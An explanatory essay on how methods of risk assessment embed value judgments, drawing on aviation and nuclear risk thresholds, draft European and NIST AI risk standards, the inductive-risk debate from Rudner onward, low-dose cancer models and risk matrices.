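# Value judgments in methods of risk assessment

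## How standards separate the method of risk assessment from the acceptable level of risk

Risk assessment means working out what harm a product or activity could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide whether to go ahead. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators, medical device manufacturers and, more recently, AI developers all do it, and many follow a written standard. These standards usually prescribe how to carry out the assessment but leave the regulator or manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

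Separating the method of risk assessment from the acceptable level of risk treats the assessment as technical and the choice of level as a value judgment. Critics argue that the assessment also involves value judgments, some of which can decide the outcome before anyone sets an acceptable level.

*Risk* is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard usually known as prEN 18228, builds on these two components, as do most product safety standards. The definition does not specify how to combine them, so an assessor could multiply them, look them up in a table, or let severity override probability altogether.

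The *method* is the set of rules that turns evidence into a risk rating: the categories of harm, the scales and units, the comparisons, and the ways of combining and adding. The *acceptable level* is the amount of risk that someone declares tolerable. *Acceptance criteria* are the written rules that state this level and how to compare a rating with it. The *verdict* is the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, not acceptable, or acceptable after further measures. A *value judgment* is a choice that evidence and logic leave open and that depends on what people think is good, bad or fair.

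### The steps of an assessment

An assessor first identifies hazards (potential sources of harm) and the chains of events through which each could hurt someone. The assessor then estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and evaluates the risk by comparing the result with the acceptance criteria. If the risk is too high, the designers add protective measures and the assessor estimates again. Somebody then has to accept or refuse the risk that remains (the *residual risk*), first for each hazard and then for all the hazards together (the *overall residual risk*).

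Organisations use the acceptable level of risk at the evaluation step, but they are supposed to write it down much earlier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts this in a planning stage, before any search for hazards. Setting the level first makes it harder to adjust to fit an inconvenient estimate. However, organisations also set the criteria for measuring risk during this planning stage. So the same people may well choose both the criteria and the acceptable level at the same time, although in theory the first choice calls for expertise and the second for some kind of authority.

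### Two declared levels

The best-known declared level comes from aviation. US rules require that any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that causes multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. For a "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the flight crew, the limit is one in ten million. Classing a failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic therefore relaxes the limit a hundredfold.

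The FAA, in an appendix, traces the figure of one in a billion to the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority was working out requirements for Concorde. The authority took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in ten million for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target. The figure commonly quoted as the acceptable level of risk therefore depends partly on an assumption made to simplify the method of assessment.

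The FAA is cautious about relying on the numerical probability values. It treats a result within a factor of three of the required value as close enough. It does not normally accept that a single failure is extremely improbable, however small the calculated probability, and meeting the required value is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also states that the values are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because the approach as a whole, including fail-safe design, has continued to produce acceptable safety in service.

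British nuclear regulation uses two risk thresholds where aviation uses one. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls the upper one the "basic safety level" and the lower one the "regulatory focus level". Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and inspectors should not ask for further improvements when risk is below the lower one. Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whether it is above, between or below the two thresholds.

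| Harm from radiation accidents | Upper line, per year | Lower line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one individual, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The framework has no legal status of its own, and an existing plant above the upper line may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. ONR also specifies a method. It wants operators to compare a realistic or "best estimate" figure with these lines, because the older framework behind them drew on actual industrial data. Suppose an operator's best estimate of the yearly risk to an individual is 1 in 20,000, and a second analyst, using the same evidence but making a cautious assumption at each step, arrives at 1 in 5,000. Only the second figure is above the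 upper line. This difference could arise in practice, because ONR allows reasonably conservative assumptions where a best estimate is not practicable.

Regulators change the levels of risk they accept. In its consultation, ONR (2026) proposes raising the lower line for the yearly dose to a person off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, partly because of how accurately doses can be measured in practice. It plans to publish the final principles by the end of 2026 and to update the risk framework again after a government panel reports on what nuclear risk is tolerable.

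### The separation in AI documents

Most documents on AI do not specify an acceptable level of risk. Under the scope that CEN-CENELEC gives prEN 18228, providers must set objective criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels." A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider therefore both assesses the risk and sets the acceptable level. This separation is weaker than in nuclear regulation, where a regulator publishes the limits and the operator calculates the risk.

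CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, wrote the draft at the request of the European Commission to support the EU's AI Act. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the draft's opening pages, gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the European enquiry and 30 March 2027 as the publication date. For Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a public enquiry period from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

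The draft sets no acceptable level of risk, but it closely regulates how a provider arrives at one. Its clause headings cover identifying hazards and foreseeable misuse, estimating and evaluating risk, testing, an order of preference among protective measures, and monitoring after sale. They also cover a process for establishing and updating the criteria for residual risk, another for the overall residual risk, and a management policy to govern both. Annexes deal with criteria for interference with fundamental rights and with the evidence behind the criteria. According to the table of contents, setting acceptability criteria takes up about four pages and estimating risk two.

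The text that iTeh Standards reproduces defines an "acceptable risk" as one accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". This places values in the acceptable level of risk, as the theory of separation requires. But the definition of harm also contains choices. The drafters took it from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in standards, and added interference with fundamental rights. They also deleted damage to property and the environment, which now counts only when it can lead to injury or to an interference with rights. An interference with rights counts even if it causes no detriment and the person never learns of it. Each of these choices may well be right for a law about health, safety and rights, but none is a finding of fact, and the provider encounters them before it writes any acceptance criteria.

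The American counterpart is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST is now revising. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk in much the same way and states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST argues that this tolerance depends on the application and may change as systems and norms change. Where no law or sector guideline sets a tolerance, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable one themselves.

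NIST does not keep strictly to this. The same chapter advises that development and deployment should cease where "catastrophic risks are present", until someone can manage them sufficiently. This sets a kind of acceptable level, though not a numerical one, and it applies only once the assessor's method has classed a risk as catastrophic. NIST also acknowledges that those who develop metrics may include factors unrelated to the actual impact or overlook differences between affected groups.

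Ziosi and colleagues observe that most developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, state their criteria as capability thresholds. These are levels of ability that trigger safeguards and stand in for a level of risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to define their own tiers of risk.

### Why the separation appeals, and how to test it

There are good reasons to separate the method of risk assessment from the acceptable level of risk. An engineer who knows how often a valve sticks has no special standing to decide how many deaths a town should accept, and few people would want that decision hidden in a technical appendix. This was much of the appeal of the distinction between assessing and managing risk that a 1983 US National Research Council report urged federal agencies to make. The separation is also a current political demand.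 A British review of nuclear regulation argued, according to Nuclear Engineering International, that the government and not individual regulators must define the national standard for tolerable risk, and ministers have since told the UK Parliament that they will convene an expert panel on the framework. Separation also has practical benefits, since a single method can serve many products and countries with different tolerances for risk, an auditor can check whether a company followed it, and a society that changes its mind about risk can change the acceptable level without rewriting every procedure.

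All of this depends on the acceptable level of risk determining the verdict. To test whether it does, one can hold the evidence and the declared level fixed, change the method, and see whether the verdict changes. The level has to make sense under both methods, as "no more than one death in a million years" does. "Nothing rated worse than medium" would not work, because "medium" has no meaning apart from the method that assigns it.

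The Concorde arithmetic gives a simple example. The original target was one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. One method adds up the probabilities of these failures and compares the sum with the target. The other method, the shortcut, holds each failure condition to a hundredth of the target. The following figures for two airliners are invented.

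| | Catastrophic failure conditions | Probability of each | Sum | Verdict by adding | Verdict by shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner A | 500 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| Airliner B | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Both verdicts flip even though the evidence and the target stay the same. (Allowing a factor of three, as the FAA does, would not prevent either reversal.) This shows only that the verdict depends on the method. Showing that the choice of method was a value judgment and not just a convenience requires a further argument, for instance that whoever adopted the shortcut was deciding how much unnoticed danger to accept in exchange for a simpler procedure.

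Critics of the separation make three claims of different strength, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that methods contain value judgments. This could be true and make no practical difference, if every design's risk were so far from the acceptable level that no reasonable change of method would change the verdict. A stronger claim is that these judgments can change verdicts even when the acceptable level stays the same. The airliner example shows that this is possible, but its figures are invented, so it can't show how often this happens. The strongest claim is that the method determines the verdict whatever acceptable level anyone declares.

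A regulator who understands the method can answer that last claim by moving the level. If she knows that airliner A has 500 failure conditions, she can tighten the limit on each to one in five billion, and A correctly fails. This works for one aircraft, but no single limit works for both A and B. Any limit strict enough to reject A also rejects B, which should pass, because the shortcut ranks the two in the wrong order and changing the limit does not change the ranking. She would need a separate limit for each aircraft, and to calculate those she would have to count the failure conditions, which is part of the work the shortcut was supposed to save.

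A stricter acceptable level of risk cannot make up for some choices of method. Suppose an AI system damaged a habitat without endangering anybody's health or rights. prEN 18228's definition of harm excludes such damage, so it adds nothing to the assessed risk, and even an acceptable level of zero would not rule it out.

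## The argument that risk assessment cannot be free of values

The Concorde shortcut can reverse a verdict, but this does not prove that choosing it involves a value judgment. To show that it does, critics usually use the argument from inductive risk. *Inductive risk* is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm the error would do.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

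The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one may be wrong.
3. The scientist therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
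4. How bad an error would be is a question of value, so making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. An inspector should want stronger evidence before passing the drug, and how much stronger depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that a batch is bad, R the harm from releasing a bad batch, and S the harm from scrapping a good one. The expected harm is p × R from releasing the batch and (1 − p) × S from scrapping it, so releasing is better only if p is below S / (R + S). If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for belt buckles, the limit is one half. If releasing a poisoned drug is 999 times as bad as scrapping a sound one, the limit is one in a thousand. A 1% chance of a fault is therefore acceptable for the buckles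 but is ten times the limit for the drug.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) summarises his reply as saying that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others judge whether these are certain enough to act on. The scientist supplies p, and the decision-maker supplies R and S. One of Jeffrey's examples was whether a stock of vaccine is free of active polio virus. The stock might go to children or to laboratory animals, and a scientist who does not know which has no single value of R to use. Jeffrey was in effect defending the separation between assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it.

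The usual reply is that the claim "the probability is 1%" could also be wrong. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, credit Rudner with anticipating this point. Anyone who states a probability has to decide how many possible sources of error to look into and how precise a figure to give, and each choice has advantages and disadvantages.

MacGillivray finds the rejoinder unpersuasive, because an assessor who is uncertain about a probability can combine the possible values into a single probability. If she thinks the chance of contamination is equally likely to be 2% or zero, her overall probability is 1%. She can also report how much she expects new data to change that figure. However, she can calculate it only after someone has listed the possible values and given each a weight.

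Heather Douglas, in work published in 2000 and 2009, extended the argument to choices made inside a study. Before calculating a probability, a scientist has to select a model, interpret ambiguous data and weigh conflicting evidence. She can decline to accept the final hypothesis, but she can't produce a result without making these earlier choices. Suppose a chemical gives rats benign tumours, some of which would probably have become malignant. Counting them as evidence of cancer risks a false alarm, while leaving them out risks missing a real danger. A reader who sees only the resulting probability cannot tell which choice the scientist made.

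### What the National Research Council separated

US regulators were already facing choices of this kind. During the 1970s, federal agencies developed procedures for estimating the cancer risk from chemicals, and scientists, companies and public-interest groups soon criticised the procedures. One proposal was to move risk assessment from the agencies to a separate scientific body, so that officials could not adjust an assessment to suit a decision they had already made. Congress ordered a study, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

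The committee defined risk assessment as characterising the harm that exposure to a hazard could do to people's health. It defined risk management as comparing possible regulations and choosing among them, which it said required value judgments about acceptable risk and reasonable cost.

But the committee recognized that assessment also involves such judgments. It listed the points at which an assessor must infer something the data do not settle, and found 25 in identifying hazards and 13 in relating dose to response. For instance, an assessor must decide whether one positive animal study is enough or two are needed, and whether a negative study should count for less than a positive one. The committee called the scientifically plausible answers "inference options", and wrote that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine," some of the choices among them. It called these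 choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the policy involved in risk management.

The Red Book therefore treated some policy judgments as part of risk assessment and did not draw its line between facts and values. According to the National Academies' summary, agencies should distinguish the "scientific findings and policy judgments embodied in risk assessments" from the political, economic and technical considerations that influence the choice of regulation.

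The committee also rejected the idea of a separate organisation. It thought the basic problem was a lack of knowledge, which reorganising would not fix, and that separate assessors would respond less well to regulators' needs. It recommended uniform written guidelines instead. Without them, an agency could choose cautious options for the chemicals it wanted to regulate and less cautious ones for the others.

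Vareman and Persson (2010), in *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?*, ask whether risk assessment can be separated from risk management even in principle. People who favour the separation want risk management to serve society's goals and the assessment of facts to be free of political views. Vareman and Persson compared a risk assessment with a paradigmatic example of good science and concluded that both involve the same kind of values, including some from outside science. If they are right, giving risk assessment to scientists does not keep such values out of it.

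### Cancer risk at low doses

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted guidelines in 1986 that turned several of these inference options into defaults, which are general approaches that assessors use when they lack specific evidence about a chemical. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the EPA's default for cancer at low doses in effect "assigns the burden of persuasion" to anyone who wants to use a different approach.

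Assessors need this default because experiments cannot measure the risks regulators care about. Laboratories usually give one group of animals the highest dose the animals can tolerate and another group half that dose, while people typically encounter far less. The largest study on record as of 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed to measure only the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators were often concerned with smaller risks, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. To estimate these, an assessor fits a curve to the high-dose results and extends it to lower doses.

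The shape of the curve then matters greatly. The EPA's default assumed that any dose carries some risk, and that at low doses the risk is roughly proportional to the dose. The alternative is that the chemical does no harm below some threshold. Consider an example with invented figures that, for simplicity, treats mice and people as equally sensitive. A laboratory finds 10 extra tumours in 100 mice given a dose of 100 units, and 5 in another 100 mice given 50 units. Workers in a factory receive 1 unit. The acceptable level is a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, which the EPA came to presume acceptable for the person most exposed to an air pollutant.

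| | No threshold | Threshold at 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours expected in 100 mice at 100 units | 10 | 10 |
| Tumours expected in 100 mice at 50 units | 5 | 4.7 |
| Workers' risk at 1 unit | 1 in 1,000 | Zero |
| Largest acceptable dose | 0.1 units | About 5.1 units |
| Verdict on the factory | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

The laboratory cannot distinguish 5 expected tumours from 4.7, so both curves fit the evidence, but they lead to opposite verdicts. The curves also differ in more than strictness. With the threshold, the factory passes at every acceptable level of risk, including zero, whereas without it the factory passes only if the regulator accepts a high enough risk, such as 1 in 1,000.

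More research does not easily settle whether a threshold exists. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, describes thresholds as plausible but impossible to confirm at the time. A study of 24,000 animals seemed to show a threshold for bladder tumours, but it disappeared when analysts plotted the same data on a finer scale. Even if each person has a threshold, the same one probably does not apply to everyone.

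Models without a threshold can also give different estimates. An earlier National Research Council report used three such models to estimate the concentration of dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03 parts per billion with the one-hit model, 0.04 with the multistage model and 2.7 with the multihit model. (The Red Book reproduces these numbers but misreads them. The one-hit model gives the highest risk per unit of dose, because it takes the smallest dose to reach the same risk.) If the acceptable risk is one in a million, a concentration of 1 part per billion is too high under the one-hit and multistage models but acceptable under the multihit model.

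The choice of curve depends partly on biology. The Red Book's committee noted that five curves fitted the results of one experiment on mice, and that most experts would discard one of them because no plausible mechanism could produce it. Scientists also had reason to suspect that some carcinogens have no threshold, since even one molecule might slightly raise the risk of a tumour. But where more than one curve is biologically plausible, Rudner's third premise applies. Wrongly assuming a threshold leads to deaths, while wrongly assuming that there is none wastes money and deprives people of useful products. A default that requires proof of a threshold treats the first error as worse.

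Regulators make the opposite assumption about most other poisons. In the early 1950s two scientists at the Food and Drug Administration proposed taking the highest dose that had no observed effect on animals and dividing it by 100. They allowed a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and another 10 because some people may be more sensitive than average. They claimed a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for the resulting dose but did not estimate the probability of harm, so the method cannot show whether a dose meets an acceptable risk level such as 1 in 10,000.

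### Complaints from both directions

One group of critics believes the methods are too cautious. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulatory Program of the United States Government* (1990) discussed "conservative" risk assessment, which errs towards overstating danger. In the document's opening message, President George H. W. Bush put the direct costs of federal regulation at up to $175 billion a year.

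*The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (Belzer, 1991) summarises the complaint that worst-case assumptions could overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude. These assumptions also built margins of safety into the estimates, although, on this view, the size of the margin is a value judgment that should belong to the officials who manage risk. According to the complaint, agencies therefore spent money on trivial risks and neglected larger ones. The OMB report caused an uproar in the agencies, and an invited workshop met in Boston in March 1991 to review it, according to *Summary of Workshop to Review an OMB Report on Regulatory Risk Assessment* (Evans, Graham and colleagues).

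Belzer gives several examples of such margins. To convert a dose from animals to people, an assessor can scale it by body weight or by surface area, and there are scientific reasons for each. Scaling by surface area gives risk estimates seven to twelve times higher, and the EPA's guidelines required it in all but exceptional cases. Assessors also often used the results from whichever species, strain and sex had reacted most strongly. The effects of these choices multiply, so if three of them each raise the estimate tenfold, the final figure is a thousand times higher, although nobody has ever declared a margin that large.

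Belzer's most striking example is cadmium, a metal for which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration was proposing a new workplace limit. The agency tried five models. Near the proposed limit, two gave a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000, which policymakers often regard as unacceptable, and two gave essentially no risk. Belzer writes that none of the five had a better biological basis than the others, and that the agency based its case on one of them, the multistage model. He worked as an economist at the Office of Management and Budget, so he was defending his own employer's position. But whether or not the agency was too cautious, the cadmium case shows that a regulator's choice of model could determine whether it found any risk to regulate.

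Other critics think that the methods favour industry. MacGillivray mentions the suspicion that risk assessments are simply a tool for advancing economic interests at the expense of health and the environment. The National Research Council's 1994 report lists, without endorsing it, the criticism that the EPA neglected how chemicals can strengthen each other's effects and how much people differ in their reactions to them. Both omissions would make the estimated risk too low. For example, cigarette smoke and asbestos together cause far more cancer than data on each alone would suggest. Assessors often lacked data on other combinations, and many then ignored the possibility of such an effect.

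The choice of what to measure can also favour one side. In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) describe American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might reasonably use deaths per ton, while a union leader might reasonably use deaths per employee. More evidence about accidents would not show which of them is right.

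The two groups disagree about the direction of the bias, and both could be right about different parts of the same assessment. An agency might overstate the risk of each chemical by assuming no threshold, and understate the risk of all of them together by ignoring how they interact. The groups also want different remedies. Belzer wants assessors to give a best estimate, or a range with probabilities, and let officials add a margin openly. Kunreuther and Slovic want the public to take part in the assessment itself.

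### MacGillivray's defence of neutral assessment

In a 2019 paper, MacGillivray defends value neutrality in risk assessment, but only for what he calls "core scientific inference", meaning the analysis, synthesis and interpretation of evidence. He considers it ludicrous to think that risk analysis as a whole could be free of values. In his view, the choices of which risks to study, how to evaluate their consequences and which criteria to use for decisions all depend on values. Within core scientific inference, he thinks assessors should aim only for conclusions that match reality.

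He argues that the philosophers wrongly picture assessors as testing a hypothesis, such as "this chemical causes cancer", and then accepting or rejecting it. That was reasonable in Rudner's day. In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. But chemists then found far more carcinogens in food than anyone had expected, with very different potencies, and regulators began to ask how large a risk is. An assessor who estimates the size of a risk does not need to decide whether a chemical is "safe".

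The philosophers' picture also leaves out most sources of error. A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the chemical had no effect. It accounts only for random error and assumes that the measurements are accurate and nothing else distorts the results. In risk assessment, these other errors are usually a larger problem than random error. MacGillivray doubts that an analyst can estimate the probability and consequences of every such error by introspection and adjust each choice to match. He recommends formal methods instead, such as varying the uncertain inputs, running several models, asking experts for probabilities in a structured way, and reporting the results for every reasonable version of the data. The decision-maker then sees the full range of results and applies values to it openly.

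Another objection, which goes back to Jeffrey, is that the consequences of an error depend on how the assessment is used. A town might respond to a flood risk by building levees, moving residents or improving its evacuation plans. Overestimating the risk would waste a different amount in each case, so an assessor who wanted to allow for the consequences of error would need a separate estimate for each plan. She would also have to foresee uses that nobody has yet thought of, because assessments often inform decisions far removed from the original one. Philosophers also tend to understate the harm of overestimating a risk. They often describe excessive regulation as merely an expense for industry, but public money spent on a false alarm cannot be spent on other things that would improve people's lives.

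MacGillivray also asks what authority scientists have to decide which social consequences matter most. They are unelected and unrepresentative of the public, and they have no special expertise in morality. If they give decision-makers a neutral assessment, others can apply their own values to it.

He concedes that formal methods are expensive and that assessors can rarely use them to describe every source of uncertainty. He also accepts that cautious rules of thumb may work better than a search for the best policy when uncertainty is very deep.

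Assessors often have little freedom, because regulations and conventions already specify which model to use or how to weigh different kinds of evidence. MacGillivray grants that this only shifts the argument to the institutions that write the rules. He calls an argument about their obligations "more sensible", since institutions have the time, expertise and authority to weigh the consequences of error. Of his concessions, this one matters most for safety standards, because a committee drafting a standard is such an institution.

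### The published reply

Hicks and colleagues agree that philosophers have too often used an oversimplified picture of policy, in which strict regulation benefits health and lax regulation benefits the economy. But they deny that the argument applies only to hypothesis testing. They think the problem arises in any inference whose conclusion could be false even when the evidence is correct, which includes nearly all scientific inference.

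They find a value judgment in MacGillivray's own account of good assessment, which calls for predictions that are both informative and reliable. An assessor can make a prediction more reliable by hedging, but the more she hedges, the less she tells the decision-maker. For example, "The risk is between zero and 1 in 100" is very likely true but almost useless. Somebody has to choose how much reliability to give up for a more useful answer, since no formula can determine how much.

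The same applies to formal methods. An assessor who runs several models still has to decide which ones to run, how many, and which data are good enough to count as evidence. A stricter standard for data keeps out more bad data but also excludes more accurate data. In the cadmium case, running all five models is more honest than running one, but someone still had to choose which five to run.

Hicks and colleagues reply to the objection about authority that the values need not be the scientists' own. An assessor could follow the values of elected representatives, or the mandate that a legislature has given an agency. Hicks and colleagues cite Douglas's discussion of a case in which an assessment successfully brought in the public's view of which errors were worse. Douglas holds scientists responsible only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen, much as the law does in cases of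 negligence.

They compare this difficulty with that of obtaining informed consent in medical research. Consent is often hard to obtain properly, but nobody concludes that researchers should stop seeking it. Universities and governments have introduced review boards, training and rules to help. Rules could help with inductive risk too, but only if the people who write them consider the harm that errors would do. This is close to MacGillivray's concession about institutions, although he and his critics disagree about whether to call the result neutral.

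### Which premises survive, and when they affect verdicts

Nobody in this debate disputes Rudner's second premise, that evidence leaves room for error. His first premise is too strong as stated, because an assessor can report probabilities or ranges without accepting any hypothesis about whether a product is safe. Jeffrey's reply does not refute a narrower version, which is that an assessor or guideline writer must settle questions that the evidence leaves open before anyone can produce a figure. The third premise holds for those questions, provided that someone can foresee the consequences of an error. It does not apply to questions that the science settles, such as whether to use the curve that most experts would discard.

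These premises support the claim that methods contain value judgments, but they do not show that the judgments change verdicts. A judgment can change a verdict only if the options that the evidence leaves open give risk estimates on both sides of the acceptable level. Under all three models of dimethylnitrosamine, a concentration below 0.03 parts per billion meets a risk level of one in a million, and one above 2.7 does not. The choice of model affects the verdict only between these concentrations, which differ by a factor of ninety, and whether a particular exposure falls in that range is a question of fact.

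MacGillivray's remedy would be to report all three models. This is an improvement, but the declared level would no longer be enough to decide whether a concentration in that range is acceptable, because some of the estimates meet it and others do not. The acceptance criteria would need an extra rule. If every model must meet the level, the largest acceptable concentration is 0.03 parts per billion. If the average of the three must meet it, the limit is about 0.05, and if one model is enough, it is 2.7. Choosing among these rules is a value judgment, now made openly in the acceptance criteria, where supporters of the separation want it. But whoever sets the acceptable level can no longer just name a number and has to understand the method well enough to write the rule.

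The argument from inductive risk covers only choices that could turn out to be mistaken, which leaves out many of the choices in a method. For example, the draft European standard prEN 18228 leaves damage to habitats out of its definition of harm, and no experiment could prove this definition false. Nor could an experiment prove it false to count deaths per ton of coal instead of per miner. MacGillivray accepts that evaluating consequences depends on values, so he does not claim that choices like these can be neutral. Both sides of this debate agree that a method contains value judgments when it sorts harms into categories or specifies how to compare them.

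## What a risk matrix decides before any risk is entered

The *risk matrix* is a common tool for sorting and comparing harms. It is a table that assigns a priority or colour to each pairing of a likelihood band and a severity band. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists applications ranging from terrorism and climate change to highway construction. Before an assessor puts a hazard in a cell and reads off the colour, somebody has already chosen the edges of the bands and coloured the cells.

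### A small matrix and its hidden limit

Suppose a company that runs chemical plants draws up the following matrix.

| Likelihood per year | 1 to 9 deaths | 10 to 99 deaths | 100 to 999 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | Green | Green | Yellow |

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel report in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* that in the oil and gas industry, green generally means "acceptable", yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means "unacceptable, mitigation required". If the chemical company reads the colours in the same way, the matrix already contains its acceptance criteria. The board may later declare that it will tolerate no red risks, but somebody has already decided which cells are red.

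The edges and colours in these criteria imply a threshold of 0.1 expected deaths a year, although nobody wrote that down as the acceptable level. Expected deaths per year are the likelihood of an accident multiplied by the deaths it would cause. The worst hazard that fits in a green cell has a likelihood just below 1 in 1,000 and would kill 99 people, which comes to about 0.099 expected deaths a year. The mildest hazard in a red cell, such as a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10 people, comes to 0.1. So the company never calls a hazard acceptable if it exceeds 0.1 expected deaths a year, or unacceptable if it falls below that.

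Moving the boundary between two likelihood bands can also change a hazard's rating. A hazard with a 1 in 800 chance per year of killing 20 people is yellow. If the company raises the top of its lowest likelihood band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the same hazard becomes green.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), a code of practice for munitions and explosives, tells project teams to tailor the matrix to the system and justify its structure. It explains that whether the measures taken against a risk are good enough depends on where the boundaries lie between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks, and that the choice of boundaries reflects stakeholders' preferences as well as what is practicable. When a project involves several countries, all the partners should agree the criteria. The ministry therefore treats drawing the matrix as part of deciding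 what level of risk is acceptable, rather than as a technical step before that decision.

### What Cox's conditions allow

Cox asked how closely the colours of a risk matrix can match a ranking by *expected harm*, which is probability multiplied by severity for a hazard with a single outcome. Eight to Late's blog post on the paper, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains his conditions and some of the proofs. Both axes run from 0 to 1, where 1 on the severity axis is the worst harm considered. The bands on each axis are equally wide, and a hazard can lie anywhere in a cell.

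The mildest condition, *weak consistency*, requires every hazard in a red cell to have a greater expected harm than every hazard in a green cell. It does not constrain yellow cells, but it still rules out many colourings.

For example, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose that severity increases to the right and likelihood increases upwards, and that a green cell lies immediately to the left of a red one, with their shared edge at a severity of 0.5.

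1. Take two points on the shared edge, one at a likelihood of 0.6 and the other at 0.4. Their expected harms are 0.30 and 0.20.
2. Move the upper point slightly to the left, to a severity of 0.49. It is now in the green cell and has an expected harm of 0.294.
3. Move the lower point slightly to the right, to a severity of 0.51. It is now in the red cell and has an expected harm of 0.204.
4. A green hazard now has a greater expected harm than a red one, which contradicts weak consistency.

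The same steps work on any shared edge, whichever cell is on the left or on top. They do not work if the cells touch only at a corner, because the proof requires two points on the boundary.

A red cell also cannot lie in the lowest likelihood band. That band extends down to zero, so a red cell there would contain hazards with expected harms arbitrarily close to zero. Any green cell contains some hazard with a positive expected harm, say 0.01. A hazard in the red cell with a likelihood of 0.001 has an expected harm of at most 0.001, because severity cannot exceed 1, so the green hazard is again worse than the red one. The same argument with the axes exchanged shows that a red cell cannot lie in the lowest severity band.

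This second proof depends on the lowest band reaching zero or close to it. If a matrix left out likelihoods below 1 in 10,000, a red cell in its lowest band might be consistent. The chemical company's likelihood axis extends to zero, but its severity axis starts at one death. Its matrix meets weak consistency because its worst green hazard comes to 0.099 and its mildest red hazard comes to 0.1.

### The cell for rare catastrophes

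Suppose the company is uneasy about the bottom right cell, where an accident is unlikely but could kill hundreds of people, and changes it from yellow to red. A 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing 100 people is now unacceptable, although it amounts to 0.00001 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 200 chance per year of killing 8 people is still green, although it amounts to 0.04 expected deaths a year, which is four thousand times as many.

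Giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents does not by itself justify the red cell. The company could reasonably hold that one accident with a hundred deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with one death each. But even if each death in a large accident counts a thousand times as much, the first hazard comes to 0.01, which is still less than 0.04. A small enough probability will cancel out any finite extra weight. By colouring the whole cell red, the company has decided that once a possible accident is bad enough, its probability no longer matters.

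That is a value judgment, unless the company's reason is that it distrusts very small probability estimates. The FAA, for a similar reason, does not accept that a single failure is extremely improbable, whatever the calculated probability. Such a company would be making a claim about the quality of its evidence, but it would still have to decide how much protection it wants against its own errors.

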